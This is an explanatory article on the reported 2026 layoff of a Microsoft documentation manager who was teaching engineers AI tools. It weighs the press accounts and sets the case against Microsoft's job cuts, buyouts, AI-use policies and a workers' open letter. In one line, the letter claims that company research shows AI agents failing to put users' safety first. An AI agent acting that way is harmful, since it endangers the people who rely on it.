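# The layoff of a 24-year Microsoft employee who was teaching engineers to use AI

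## The layoff and how it was reported

Laura Williams, a software documentation specialist, worked at Microsoft for 24 years, most recently as a Principal Knowledge Engineering Manager. Microsoft laid her off in the autumn of 2026. According to press reports from late November, she was running a 90-minute session teaching engineers to write documentation with AI when she received a meeting invitation. At the meeting, she learned that she was losing her job.

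The story appeared in the press in at least three languages within four days. The Indian business magazine Business Today published *Microsoft employee spent 24 years at the company, got laid off* (2026) in English on November 24. Half an hour earlier, the Indian Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy had published *24 ఏళ్లు సంస్థ కోసం శ్రమిస్తే* (2026), whose headline begins, roughly, "24 years of toil for the company, an end with a single email". The most detailed chronology is in itmania.hu's Hungarian article *Éppen a mesterséges intelligencia használatát oktatta, amikor közölték vele, hogy elbocsátják* ("She was just teaching the use of artificial intelligence when they told her they were dismissing her"), published on November 27.

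All three articles are secondary sources. Andhrajyothy mentions that Williams wrote about the layoff on social media, and Business Today refers to a farewell message, so the story seems to come from her own words. But neither the Telugu nor the Hungarian article links to that message. The Hungarian one instead embeds a Facebook post by the page jist.india, which adds at least one more retelling between Williams and the reader.

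### The job and the terms

Technical documentation is the written instructions and reference pages for a software product, which explain things like how to install it, what each setting does, and what an error message means. Large software companies employ people to write these pages full time. In *Goodbye, Microsoft*, Randolph (2026) described one such job at Microsoft, a Senior Content Developer who looked after all the documentation for SQL Server, the company's database system.

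"Principal" is a senior grade at Microsoft. A documentation manager usually decides which pages a product needs, divides them among writers, gets engineers to check the drafts, and revises everything when the product changes. "Knowledge engineering" is a less familiar term than "technical writing", and neither the Hungarian nor the Telugu article lists Williams's daily tasks, so this describes the job in general.

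According to itmania.hu, she singled out two products in her farewell, Intune and Purview. Intune is a service that an employer's IT department uses to manage staff laptops and phones. An administrator can use it to install programs, require a passcode or erase a lost device. Purview is a set of tools for controlling a company's data. It helps staff find and label sensitive files, restrict where those files can go, and keep records for as long as the law requires. Most readers of this documentation are administrators, and a wrong instruction might lock employees out of their machines or expose the files that the product should protect.

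Business Today reports that Williams was teaching engineering teams to use "AI tools" to create their own documentation. Such tools generally run on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a request. An engineer who has just built a feature can give the model the code and some notes, ask for a draft page, and then correct the draft. Without such a tool, the engineer would normally explain the feature to a writer, who would draft the page and send it back for checking. Williams was therefore teaching engineers to do part of her own profession's work themselves, which is why readers saw more in the story than bad timing.

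In a layoff, the employer dismisses an employee because it is removing the position. Firing, in ordinary American usage, is dismissal for conduct or poor performance, and the employer often looks for a replacement. In a buyout, the employee chooses to resign in return for money and benefits. Microsoft calls this a "voluntary exit" offer, and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft's 'voluntary exit' offer explained*, reported that the company expected fewer than 30% to accept one.

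Williams was probably laid off, though the evidence is thinner than the headlines make it look. Business Today says she was "laid off", and Andhrajyothy's Telugu article opens with a passage on layoffs around the world. The Hungarian article uses *elbocsátás*, an everyday word for dismissal that could equally describe a firing. Neither the Hungarian nor the Telugu article mentions any complaint about her work or any offer to leave that she could have refused. Nobody has published the letter or email that would confirm a layoff.

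### Where the accounts differ

The Hungarian and Telugu articles agree on her surname, her title, her length of service and the AI training, but they differ on several other points.

| Point | itmania.hu (Hungarian) | Andhrajyothy (Telugu) |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Laura | గాలారా ("Galara") |
| Training | A 90-minute session for engineers on writing documentation with AI | A special training programme on AI |
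| How the news came | An invitation to a meeting, then the news at the meeting | An email with the news in it |
| Date | Told on September 22, 2026; employment over the next day | No date, only "recently" |
| Her view of it | An irony, and an emphatic close to her career | A shock, and a humiliating end |
| Microsoft's reason | None given | None given |

Andhrajyothy adds a syllable to the front of లారా, the usual Telugu spelling of Laura, which looks like a typing error. The surname, the unusual job title and the 24 years all match, so both articles are almost certainly about the same person.

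The accounts of how Williams learned of her dismissal are harder to reconcile. In Andhrajyothy's Telugu version, she reads the news in an email. In the Hungarian version, she receives an invitation to a meeting, titled roughly "high-priority business briefing", and hears the news there. Business Today also mentions an "unexpected meeting invitation". Since large companies normally send invitations by email, Andhrajyothy most likely combined the two steps and moved the news from the meeting into the email. The meeting version also resembles an earlier Microsoft layoff. Business Today (2025) reported that Mike Kostersitz, a product manager with 31 years at the company, received a sudden meeting invitation one morning in May 2025 and learned at the meeting, along with about 120 other people, that Microsoft had eliminated their jobs. That precedent makes the meeting version more plausible for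 Williams but doesn't prove it.

The articles differ on how Williams reacted. Only Andhrajyothy reports humiliation, in a quoted passage where she describes her shock and calls the dismissal a humiliating end to 24 years of hard work. In itmania.hu's account, she remarks on the irony and then thanks her former colleagues. Business Today also describes a farewell message thanking colleagues and teams. She could have expressed both hurt and gratitude in the same post. But if she wrote in English, as seems likely for a Microsoft manager in the United States, the Telugu quotation is a translation, possibly a loose one, and "humiliating" may be the translator's word. It would be unwise to present either the humiliation or the thanks as her exact words until the original post is found.

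The date matters most for the later argument, and itmania.hu is the only source for it. September 22 is nine weeks before the first of the three articles appeared. Readers in November could easily have thought the layoff had happened that week, and Andhrajyothy's "recently" would have encouraged the mistake. A notice period might explain the gap. American employers often tell people to stop work at once but keep paying them through a notice period, and some employees wait until it ends to post a farewell. If Williams did so, September 23 would be her last day of work, and her formal employment would have continued for some weeks, contrary to the Hungarian article. Nothing in the coverage confirms this guess.

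Some circumstantial evidence supports a layoff in late September, because Microsoft was cutting jobs at about that time. On September 24, Bishop (2026) reported in *Artists, game designers and producers hit hard as Microsoft cuts 277 jobs* on a new state filing that listed the positions Microsoft had eliminated in the Seattle region. But no report connects Williams with that filing, and she may not have worked in the region, since the Telugu article gives her location only as the United States.

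### How "while" became "because of"

The English headline says that Microsoft laid Williams off *while* she was training others in AI, which is a statement about timing. The full Hungarian headline ends with *az AI miatt*, "because of AI", which presents AI as the cause of the layoff.

The body of the Hungarian article does not support them. It describes the session, the invitation, the meeting, the dates and her thanks to colleagues, but includes no reason from Microsoft or Williams for the dismissal. It comes closest in a closing comment, where the writer wonders what AI does to job security and what may become of experts who help automate work that people used to do. Those are reasonable questions, and most of what has been written about the case since is about them, but they do not explain why Microsoft removed this position.

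Williams does not say in either article that an AI system has taken over her work, or that her managers told her it had. She reportedly called the timing ironic, but a person could find it ironic to lose a job in the middle of an AI lesson whatever the employer's reason was. The claim that AI caused her layoff comes from a headline, so it has even less support than if she had made it herself.

Microsoft has made no known public comment on her case. Neither itmania.hu nor Andhrajyothy includes a statement from the company or says that it asked for one. Andhrajyothy ends with the 4,800 job cuts that Microsoft announced in July. *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done* (Endicott, 2026) reports that the company's leadership denied at the time that AI was the cause of those cuts. That denial came eleven weeks before the date given for Williams's layoff and concerned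 a round that fell mostly on Xbox and gaming, so it should not be treated as Microsoft's answer on whether AI caused hers.

### What one account can establish

Williams is a good witness to some of this because she knows what she was doing when the invitation arrived, what the people in the meeting told her, when she stopped work and how she felt about it. If the articles report her post accurately, there is little reason to doubt the sequence of events. The main risk is that details changed in the retelling. For example, the reported email may have been a meeting.

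However, the three articles should not count as independent sources, because they appear to derive from one message and the newsrooms may have read each other's coverage. Microsoft or a colleague who was in the session could provide independent confirmation. A state filing of the kind Bishop described, which lists eliminated positions by job title, might show that the company cut a position with her title, but it would not show why.

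An employee is badly placed to know the reason for a layoff. Managers decide which positions to remove before they send out invitations, usually in discussions that the people concerned do not attend. Whoever arranged Williams's meeting had presumably settled the matter already, and may not have known or cared what else was in her calendar. The overlap between the lesson and the invitation is therefore almost no evidence of the motive. The timing could have been the same whether Microsoft removed her position because engineers could now draft their own pages, because it was merging two teams, or because it wanted to spend less on documentation. Choosing among these explanations would require knowing who does her work now, if anyone does, and whether the company would have kept the position if the AI tools had not existed.

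Other stories about Microsoft layoffs have the same weakness. In May 2025 a woman wrote a widely shared post about the dismissal of her husband after 25 years at the company. Republic World's *Microsoft Layoff Hits 25-Year Veteran Selected by Algorithm, Says Employee's Wife* (2025) reported her belief that an algorithm had picked him. Microsoft gave restructuring as the reason for that round. In August 2026 a software engineer suggested that the company had chosen him because it assumed a younger man had fewer responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft techie claims he was laid off for being 'relatively young'* (2026). Either of them may be right, but both infer how Microsoft chose people from a dismissal that many different selection rules could explain.

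The case also cannot show how common such layoffs are. That would require knowing how many people at Microsoft were teaching colleagues to use AI in 2026, how many of them the company laid off, and whether that share was higher or lower than among comparable staff who taught nobody. Press coverage is a poor guide because this layoff was reported for its irony. A Hungarian technology column would probably not have mentioned a documentation manager laid off during a routine budget review, and no one would have reported on a manager who taught the same lesson and kept her job.

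If the basic facts are right, Williams's case alone is enough to show that teaching colleagues to use AI does not guarantee an employee's job, as some employees may believe it does. She had 24 years of service and a senior grade, and she was giving the lesson when the invitation came. The conclusion holds whatever Microsoft's reason was for laying her off.

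## Microsoft's job cuts and buyouts in company statements and filings

Microsoft has not explained why it removed Williams's position, but its executives explained the company's other 2026 job cuts, sometimes at length, and state law required the company to list some of them by job title. Microsoft reduced its staff four times that year, through two buyouts and two rounds of layoffs. GeekWire (2026), a technology news site in Seattle, covered the spring buyout and the July layoffs in detail. OPB's *Microsoft lays off 268 Xbox employees in Washington state* (2026) and KIRO 7's *Microsoft cuts 300 more Washington jobs as gaming division continues its restructuring* (2026) give the fullest accounts of the September layoffs. Herrera's *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (2026) gives the fullest account of the October buyout.

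| Date in 2026 | Step | People | Where in the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Voluntary retirement offer | About 8,750 eligible, about 30% accepted | Long-serving US employees | GeekWire, Herrera |
| July 6 | Layoffs | About 4,800, or 2.1% of staff | Mostly the commercial business and Xbox | GeekWire |
| September 22 | Layoffs | 450 to 600 worldwide, 277 of them in a Washington state filing | Mostly Xbox | KIRO 7, OPB, Bishop |
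| October 26 | Voluntary exit offer | About 60,000 eligible | Many units in four countries | Herrera |

Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023, according to GeekWire. In 2025 it cut more than 15,000 in two rounds. Fortune (2025) reported that the first round, in May, eliminated about 6,000.

The spring offer was Microsoft's first voluntary retirement program. Thirty percent of eligible employees accepted, so roughly 2,600 people left by choice, and GeekWire reported that their departures made the July layoffs smaller. Williams may have been eligible, with 24 years of service, but neither the Hungarian nor the Telugu account of her case mentions the offer.

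Xbox lost only about 1,600 of the 4,800 positions cut in July, though it drew most of the attention, according to Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026). Most of the others were in the commercial business, which sells Microsoft's products to companies and advises them on their use. The 605 positions cut in Washington state included software engineers, product managers, data scientists, marketers and game designers. Xbox's chief executive, Asha Sharma, planned to cut about 3,200 gaming positions over the fiscal year that began in July, and the September layoffs continued that plan.

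Reports of the September total differ. A company spokesperson told OPB it was 500 to 600 people, while KIRO 7 cited The Seattle Times' figure of roughly 450. Reports also differ on what the number 268 covers. OPB places 268 Xbox layoffs in Washington state, but Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds more jobs, shifts next ‘Halo’ game to Activision*, counts 268 across all of Xbox Game Studios, as part of a worldwide total. This difference affects how many people outside gaming the Washington filing could have included.

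### The July memo

Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, announced the July layoffs in a memo to employees, *The latest in our company transformation*, which the company also published. She wrote that the eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI" and, two sentences later, that some of the tasks "we do every day can now be automated."

Both statements can be true because a job consists of many tasks. In a hypothetical team of ten technical writers, each spends 40% of their time on first drafts. If an AI tool halves the drafting time, the team gains the equivalent of two full-time writers. The manager can have all ten write more, or cut two positions and keep output the same. The manager would not have made those cuts without the tool, but a spokesperson could truthfully deny that AI had replaced anyone, because no AI system does all the work of either lost job.

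People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their tasks. The week before the July layoffs, Microsoft launched the Frontier Company, a $2.5 billion project that places 6,000 engineers inside customers' businesses to set up AI systems. GeekWire reported that this change was reducing some traditional sales and consulting roles and creating more technical ones. The mix of jobs was shifting because customers now wanted to buy different things. A company might also cut payroll to offset its spending on data centers. Coleman's denial is compatible with all of this, since she ruled out only the case where AI takes over a whole role.

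GeekWire slightly weakened Coleman's statement by writing that the roles are not being "directly" replaced by AI. Her memo did not include that qualification.

She did not say how managers had chosen the positions, or whether they had counted on AI to make the remaining staff faster. Her denial covered the roles eliminated "today", so it does not extend to September. She did not name the tasks that Microsoft can now automate or estimate how much time they used to take. Nor did she say what would happen to the people who had done them, beyond asking everyone to keep learning. She also warned that "other parts of our business will need to make similar changes", without naming the parts. When GeekWire interviewed her, she did not announce more layoffs but talked about retraining and regular exit offers.

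Microsoft's denial is quite credible for gaming but harder to assess for the commercial business. Sharma told staff that Xbox's profit margins were three to ten times lower than those of comparable businesses and that its studios were losing 64 cents on every dollar invested, which were reasons to cut the division regardless of AI. In the commercial business, Microsoft itself linked the restructuring to customers' use of AI. The company also had an interest in making the denial, because it wants employees to adopt AI and teach each other to use it, and they have little reason to help if they expect to lose their jobs to the tools. The memo contains nothing about documentation.

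Coleman wrote in the memo that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, which shows that managers had options other than eliminating jobs. It is unknown whether anyone looked for such a role for Williams.

### How a WARN notice works

A WARN notice is the advance notice of a large layoff that American employers must give to workers and the state. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, which took effect in 1989, requires 60 calendar days' notice. It applies to employers with 100 or more employees, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*.

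The WARN Act's notice requirement applies when an employer shuts down a site or an operating unit and at least 50 people lose their jobs. If the site stays open, the requirement normally applies only when the employer lays off at least 500 people within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the workforce, according to an older guide from the U.S. Department of Labor. There are exceptions for natural disasters, failing companies and unforeseeable business circumstances. The department can issue regulations and non-binding guidance, but the federal courts handle penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*.

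Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters, is one of the states with stricter rules. An employer there must give notice once it lays off 50 full-time workers at a single site within 30 days, whatever share of the workforce they are. The notice must include the expected layoff date, the number of employees and their job titles, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. Microsoft has about 52,000 employees in the state, so 277 layoffs are well below the federal threshold unless the company shut down an entire unit. The state rule is therefore more likely the reason for the September filing. But a filing doesn't prove that an employer had to file, because the department advises companies to report a layoff when in doubt.

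During the 60-day notice period, an employer can keep people working or send them home immediately and leave them on the payroll. If it sends them home, their last working day comes two months before their pay and benefits stop. It can also end their employment at once and pay them for the missing notice. According to Legal Aid at Work's *The W.A.R.N. Act*, a covered worker is normally entitled to either the notice or the pay. An employer that provides neither may owe up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, according to a worker's guide from the U.S. Department of Labor, so it gains little by skipping the notice. Severance is a separate payment under the company's own policy.

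Microsoft gave exactly the required 60 days' notice for its July layoffs. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft to lay off 605 employees at Redmond, WA location* dates the state notice to July 6 and says the cuts took effect on September 4.

### The September filing and Williams's last day

According to Bishop, 77 of the 277 positions in the September filing were in art, game production, game design, technical art and audio design. Software engineering was the largest category, with 60. None of these 137 positions is a documentation job, so a title like Williams's would have to be among the other 140. It is unclear whether the filing includes one. Even a matching title would not prove that the position was hers, because the state removes employee information before it posts a notice and more than one person at Microsoft may hold the same title.

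Software engineers made up 22% of the positions cut in the September round. In May 2025, they made up more than 40% of the roughly 2,000 positions Microsoft cut in Washington, according to Fortune (2025), which presented that round as a sign that AI was putting even programmers at risk. The mix of titles in the September round looks more like a gaming company closing projects. But neither percentage shows whether Microsoft singled out engineers, because that depends on their share of the company's Washington workforce. If 40% of the staff are engineers, about 40% of the people cut in a random layoff would be engineers too.

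The date matches more closely than the job titles do. Microsoft carried out the September layoffs on the 22nd, the day Williams learned she was losing her job, according to itmania.hu. A company that batches its layoffs often notifies the affected employees on the same day, so the match makes it somewhat more likely that she was part of this round. It doesn't prove that she was, because Microsoft employs about 223,000 people and may cut single positions at any time of year. The date for Williams also comes from only one secondary source.

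Williams's work suggests otherwise, because she wrote about Intune and Purview, which have nothing to do with games. Frank Shaw, then Microsoft's communications chief, told OPB that the layoffs had hit a broad range of Xbox employees and that the company had targeted no particular role. KIRO 7 reported that most of the layoffs affected Xbox, so some may have been elsewhere in the company, but perhaps not many of those were in Washington. If OPB is right that 268 Xbox employees lost their jobs in the state, and the filing covers the same people, only nine of the 277 positions were outside gaming. If the 268 were spread over studios worldwide, according to Bishop's account, that number could be larger. Williams might not appear in the Washington filing if she worked in another state or from home.

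In the Hungarian account, Williams's employment ended on September 23, one day after the meeting. If that was only her last day of work, a 60-day notice period would have run until November 21, three days before the first articles about her appeared, though the delay of about two months before those articles could have many other explanations. Microsoft might also have ended her employment on September 23 and paid her for the notice period, or it may not have had to give notice if too few of her colleagues at the same site lost their jobs. Her early exit is therefore not evidence that Microsoft broke the law or treated her unusually.

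The Washington Employment Security Department's register of mass layoff notices lists no new notice from Microsoft received between October 1 and November 4, though it lists one from Amazon, for 95 workers. Layoffs below the 50-person threshold would not appear there.

### The October exit offer

On October 26 Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, 27% of its workforce. The offer covered staff in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and India, from entry level to vice president. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer to about a quarter* that the offer, unlike the spring program, had no age or tenure requirement.

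*Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Microsoft excluded marketing, the commercial business and security from its buyout offer, but included finance, human resources, Xbox, Windows and devices, and the teams behind its Copilot assistant. A spokesperson described narrower exclusions, covering some data-center, sales and marketing employees. Nobody has published a list of eligible occupations, so it is unclear whether documentation staff could accept.

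The package is equivalent to Microsoft's standard severance. Herrera reported that American employees receive at least eight weeks' pay, with more for longer service, as well as health care, career services and continued stock vesting, through which shares promised to employees become their own. This is a poor deal for anyone who expects to keep their job, but a reasonable one for someone who was planning to leave anyway or who expects a layoff and wants to choose when to leave. An employee who had already received notice in September would have had no obvious reason to want it.

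Microsoft expected few employees to accept the offer. Its spokesperson pointed Herrera to similar programs at other large technology companies, where 3% to 5% of eligible staff had accepted, and the company later projected fewer than 3,000 acceptances. Kobie reported "fewer than 30%", which is consistent with this but much too imprecise to be useful. Over 30% of eligible employees had accepted the spring offer, but that program targeted long-serving employees, many of whom were presumably near retirement.

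Employees had until the first week of December to accept, and those who did are to leave on December 31. Microsoft has not announced how many accepted.

The offer also makes it less clear how voluntary a departure would be. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at a New York Times conference on November 18 that the aim was for everyone to feel they "had agency in making choices". In an interview with Gergely Orosz, who hosts a podcast on software engineering, he advised people who feel stuck in their teams to "vote with your feet". When Orosz asked whether AI-driven layoffs could follow the buyouts, Nadella replied that he could not promise things would stay as they were. An employee who hears this must choose between leaving now on known terms and staying with less certainty than before. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told Arshad he did not think the offer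 was a sign of major downsizing to come.

### Spending, team size and motive

Microsoft was not cutting jobs to stay solvent. Its May 2025 layoffs, for example, came weeks after it had reported profits above Wall Street's expectations. In July 2026 it was under pressure from investors. GeekWire described record spending on AI infrastructure, demands from Wall Street to hold down operating expenses, and a 30% fall in the share price that had erased about $1.2 trillion in market value in nine months. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had told investors in April that she expected headcount to decline. By late October, however, the shares had risen about 25% in six months and Microsoft still made the exit offer, so a falling share price can't be the whole explanation.

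Arshad reports that Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year, while Herrera gives a company projection of $145.3 billion in total capital spending for fiscal 2026. The larger figure probably includes data centers and equipment that Microsoft leases. Layoffs could cover only a small part of either amount. If each of the 4,800 employees who lost their jobs in July had cost the company $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting all of them would save $1.2 billion a year, about 1% of the $115.9 billion.

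The savings matter more to reported profit. Wages reduce profit in the year they are paid, but accountants spread the cost of a server or a building over the years it is used. If Microsoft spread $115.9 billion evenly over six years, the charge would be about $19 billion a year, and the $1.2 billion in savings would offset about 6% of it. Several years of heavy spending add further charges. A finance chief who wants to protect margins as these charges grow has a reason to cut staff even in departments where AI does none of the work. In that case, AI would have contributed to a layoff through its effect on the budget, and a documentation manager could lose her job even if the tools she was teaching were useless.

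Microsoft's workforce appears to have shrunk gradually, from about 228,000 employees in June 2025 to 223,000 a year later. The company laid off roughly 9,000 people in the July 2025 round, so hiring must have made up for much of the loss. The second count predates the July 2026 layoffs. When Microsoft announced those, it expected its workforce in Washington to remain at around 52,000.

Nadella has given a different reason for changing the workforce: AI lets small teams do more. His example is the team behind Cowork, an AI agent in Microsoft's office software. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as search or a code editor. The team's 11 developers direct other agents that do most of the building. "They build a software factory that builds the product", Nadella said at the November conference, and he wants much of the company to work similarly. He also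 said that software engineering would thrive under this arrangement, and that he wanted Microsoft's workforce of about 200,000 to flourish and even grow, though "configured in different ways".

The example is weaker than it sounds. A small team building a new product doesn't have to support existing customers or keep thousands of existing pages accurate, unlike the documentation staff for an established product. Nadella did not say how many developers a comparable product would have needed before AI. He also sells Cowork, so describing its developers as efficient helps advertise it. Counting only developers leaves out other contributors, such as testers, lawyers and writers. The team may need fewer writers if the agents also draft the instructions, but someone still has to check that the instructions are right if customers use the product for sensitive company data.

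Even so, Nadella's remarks are better evidence of the leadership's intentions than the July memo, because he was describing how he wants teams to work, not defending a particular layoff. They make it plausible that managers in many departments were asking in September how few people they could get by with. But he made the remarks about two months after the date given for Williams's layoff, and neither Arshad's quotations nor Coleman's memo mentions writers or documentation. The remarks don't show what reason someone in her own department gave for proposing to remove her position.

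The state filings are even weaker evidence. Washington requires employers to disclose whether a layoff results from relocation or contracting out, but not whether it results from automation. Microsoft could have cut a position purely because of AI and completed the notice correctly without mentioning it. Comparing filings from several rounds with the company's staff by occupation could still reveal a pattern. If documentation jobs kept disappearing faster than other jobs in the same units, while the amount of published documentation held steady, replacement by AI would become a serious explanation, as would outsourcing, which employers must disclose in the notices.

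## What Microsoft employees say about AI and job loss

Microsoft's executives have described AI's effect on the company in general terms, while employees have described its effect on particular jobs, including one similar to Williams's. Randolph West was responsible for all of the company's SQL Server documentation. On October 5, 2026, thirteen days after the date given for Williams's layoff, West announced a resignation effective October 16, after nearly five years in the job. West emphasized that this was not a layoff and called the decision to leave personal.

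### Why a documentation writer resigned

After ChatGPT arrived in 2022, West thought large language models would eventually end full-time technical writing. Microsoft had laid off colleagues, including some on West's team. The job seemed likely to shift from writing to supervising AI agents, or "shepherding agentic workflows", and West had no enthusiasm for that work.

The layoffs on West's team are the most useful detail, because the available information on Microsoft's state filings doesn't show whether the company cut any documentation jobs. West would know whether teammates had lost their jobs, so this is good evidence that Williams was not the only member of the company's documentation staff to be laid off. But West did not say how many people Microsoft laid off, when, or what reason it gave. The post mentions the layoffs directly after the prediction about language models, which may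 lead readers to connect the two, but West never claims that a model took over anyone's pages.

Microsoft announced the exit offer ten days after West's last day, so the offer can't have influenced West's resignation. West is not a neutral observer, though, and objects to AI companies training models on copyrighted books, including West's own.

West objects to trusting language models with decisions, not to AI in general. The post mentions using them to help write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works as intended. A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, picking each using probabilities calculated from the text so far, so the same request can produce different answers. The scripts West wrote to automate the team's routine work give the same result every time.

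That fairly describes how language models generate text, but it doesn't determine how accurate the text is, and a person can still check a draft before publication. West's doubts about the tools are also compatible with the forecast about the profession. An employer may decide that a cheap draft and a quick check by an engineer are good enough, even if a professional writer would find the result inferior.

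Layoff figures do not include resignations like West's. If Microsoft leaves the position empty, a full-time documentation job will have disappeared without a layoff, a WARN notice or a buyout. AI would have contributed to that loss by making the job less attractive to West, whether or not the tools did the job well.

### Microsoft's rules on using AI

West had to use some AI tools at work. Microsoft was already pressing employees to use AI by June 2025, when Business Insider reported on an email to managers from Julia Liuson, who ran the division that makes Microsoft's tools for software developers. Windows Central's *Using AI is no longer optional* reported that Liuson called AI "core to every role and every level" and told managers to consider employees' use of it when judging their performance. According to Davis (2025), in *'No Longer Optional'*, this covered the use of competitors' tools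 available inside the company as well as Microsoft's own.

Microsoft was also considering a formal measure of AI use for performance reviews in the following fiscal year, HR Grapevine (2025) reported, again citing Business Insider. The reported aim was to raise weak internal use of AI services such as Copilot. Microsoft sells Copilot to other employers, which is awkward if its own staff avoid it. The policy therefore had a commercial purpose even if Microsoft didn't need fewer employees.

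It is unclear whether Liuson's instruction applied to Williams's department. Windows Central noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew which teams it would affect. West's account shows that at least one documentation job required using AI tools.

A leaked document from early 2025 is more relevant to Williams. Windows Central reported that Microsoft was closely watching employees' contributions to its AI efforts to decide which people were too important to lose. By that standard, a manager who taught engineers to use AI should have been safer than most. According to Endicott, Microsoft's leaders also pointed to a growing focus on AI training when the company announced its July 2026 layoffs.

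If the reports about Williams are accurate, this standard didn't protect her. A manager can value someone's AI work and still propose cutting the position because of its cost or place in the hierarchy.

By the summer of 2026, Microsoft was trying to restrain some of the AI use it had encouraged. In August, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reported that the company had limited how many tokens staff could use. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible, and each one uses computing power. In May, Microsoft had cancelled one division's licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, citing costs. It directed the engineers to its own GitHub Copilot tool, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Workers Feel Better About Their Jobs But Worse About Their Managers*.

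When employees think their managers are measuring AI use, some will use the tools to raise their usage figures, whether or not their work improves. High usage is therefore weak evidence that AI is doing work people used to do. Adoption was also still uneven in December, when Arshad reported Nadella's remark that not every team had "got the memo" on AI.

### The open letter of November 2026

A group calling itself "Concerned Microsoft Workers" objected to these policies in an open letter to colleagues and company leaders. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) notes that the letter became widely known through a November 6 New York Times article on the buyouts. According to Sakshi Post's *Microsoft Employees Revolt Against AI* (2026), which cites the Times, the letter began circulating inside the company before Microsoft announced the exit offer on October 26. The letter was therefore not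 a reaction to the offer, although most of the public read it as one.

The group includes current and former employees. Kanchwala reported in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* that full-time staff, interns, contractors, vendors and employees of subsidiaries such as LinkedIn can all join. It is unclear how many people have signed the letter.

Its central claim, which Kerr quotes, is that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse." The workers say Microsoft pushes them to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training and no justification except speed. They describe learning a new tool, correcting its poor output, and then withdrawing features that don't work well. They also blame heavy workloads and repeated reorganizations for low morale.

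Kanchwala lists the risk of being replaced by AI among the causes of low morale. This is a fear about the future, and none of the coverage describes a named employee whose work an AI system has taken over. The fear is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about quality, because Microsoft should need more people if the tools create extra work.

Both complaints could still be correct. Managers might cut jobs because they expect savings that they never get, leaving the remaining staff to fix the errors. One department might also save money while another takes on extra work. If an engineer drafts a page with AI, the company might save a writer's salary, but customer support might spend more time answering questions about mistakes in the page. The department that cut the writer's job would see a saving even if the company as a whole saved nothing.

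Other parts of the letter have little to do with employment. The workers claim that Microsoft's own research shows AI agents failing to put users' safety first, and that the company has discussed in internal planning documents how to get people hooked on AI products. They also object to secretive data center projects and to contracts with the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. Someone could sign for any of these reasons, so the number of signatures would not show how many employees fear losing their jobs to AI.

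Kanchwala reports that the demands cover worker input and protections, protections for communities, and Microsoft's environmental promises for 2030. The main requests for employees are a say in how the company builds and uses AI, and an end to rewards or reprimands based on AI use. The second request suggests that some managers were still judging staff on their AI use in late 2026, more than a year after Liuson's email.

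Amazon employees had made similar demands in an open letter. LeadDev reported that they wanted employee groups to influence whether and how the company carried out AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes. Such a rule would at least require managers to state when AI was a reason for a layoff, information that is missing in Williams's case.

Microsoft has made no known public reply to the Concerned Microsoft Workers. Nadella spoke about AI and changing teams in his interview with Orosz, published on November 16, ten days after the Times article. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026) presents his remarks as a comment on the buyouts.

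### An AI director's layoff in 2025

Another Microsoft employee who promoted AI lost her job before Williams did. Gabriela de Queiroz, a director of AI who had worked to win the trust of AI startups, was among roughly 6,000 people laid off in May 2025. She announced it on LinkedIn the day the company confirmed the cuts. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Brutal Layoffs Hit Software Engineers, Product Managers*, she wrote that hard work, results and visibility do not make anyone "immune to restructuring". The company asked her to stop work at once, but she stayed briefly to attend meetings and say goodbye.

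Like Williams, she had a senior job that involved getting other people to use AI, learned of her layoff abruptly, and wrote a farewell with kind words for her colleagues.

Williams was teaching engineers to draft the kind of pages that her own profession writes, so replacement is a possible explanation for her layoff. That explanation doesn't apply in the same way to de Queiroz, who worked with startups outside the company, because nothing in her account suggests that they were learning to do her job. The evidence for de Queiroz's case is also stronger, because the press quoted her post directly and her layoff was part of a confirmed round.

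Microsoft's plans at the time suggest another explanation that might apply to both. IBTimes UK reported that the company wanted fewer middle managers, with more employees reporting to each one. If 60 writers work in teams of six, with one manager per team, they have ten managers. Increasing the team size to ten would eliminate four of the managers' positions, even if all 60 writers kept their jobs and AI played no part. Williams was a manager with a senior grade, so a similar reorganization in 2026 could have removed her position, though there is no direct evidence of one in her department.

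Microsoft said that the 2025 layoffs had nothing to do with individual performance. It declined to comment when the technology news site TechCrunch asked whether the growing use of AI to write code had influenced the layoffs.

### Employees who gained from AI

Some of Microsoft's content staff have had a much better experience. Microsoft (2025) published an article about a six-person internal communications team that tells employees about changes to the company's own technology. By then, AI was part of about three-quarters of the team's daily content production. The team tested it by writing email subject lines, asking Copilot for alternatives, and comparing how many people opened each version. Copilot's subject lines did as well as the team's, and sometimes better.

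Several members of the team were anxious about their jobs at first. Sarah Lundy, a senior content program manager, surveyed her colleagues about their concerns and then ran meetings on AI every two weeks for about a year. Her colleague Laura Oxford said the team worried less about being replaced as it used the tools more, and that there was now "no fear of AI taking our jobs".

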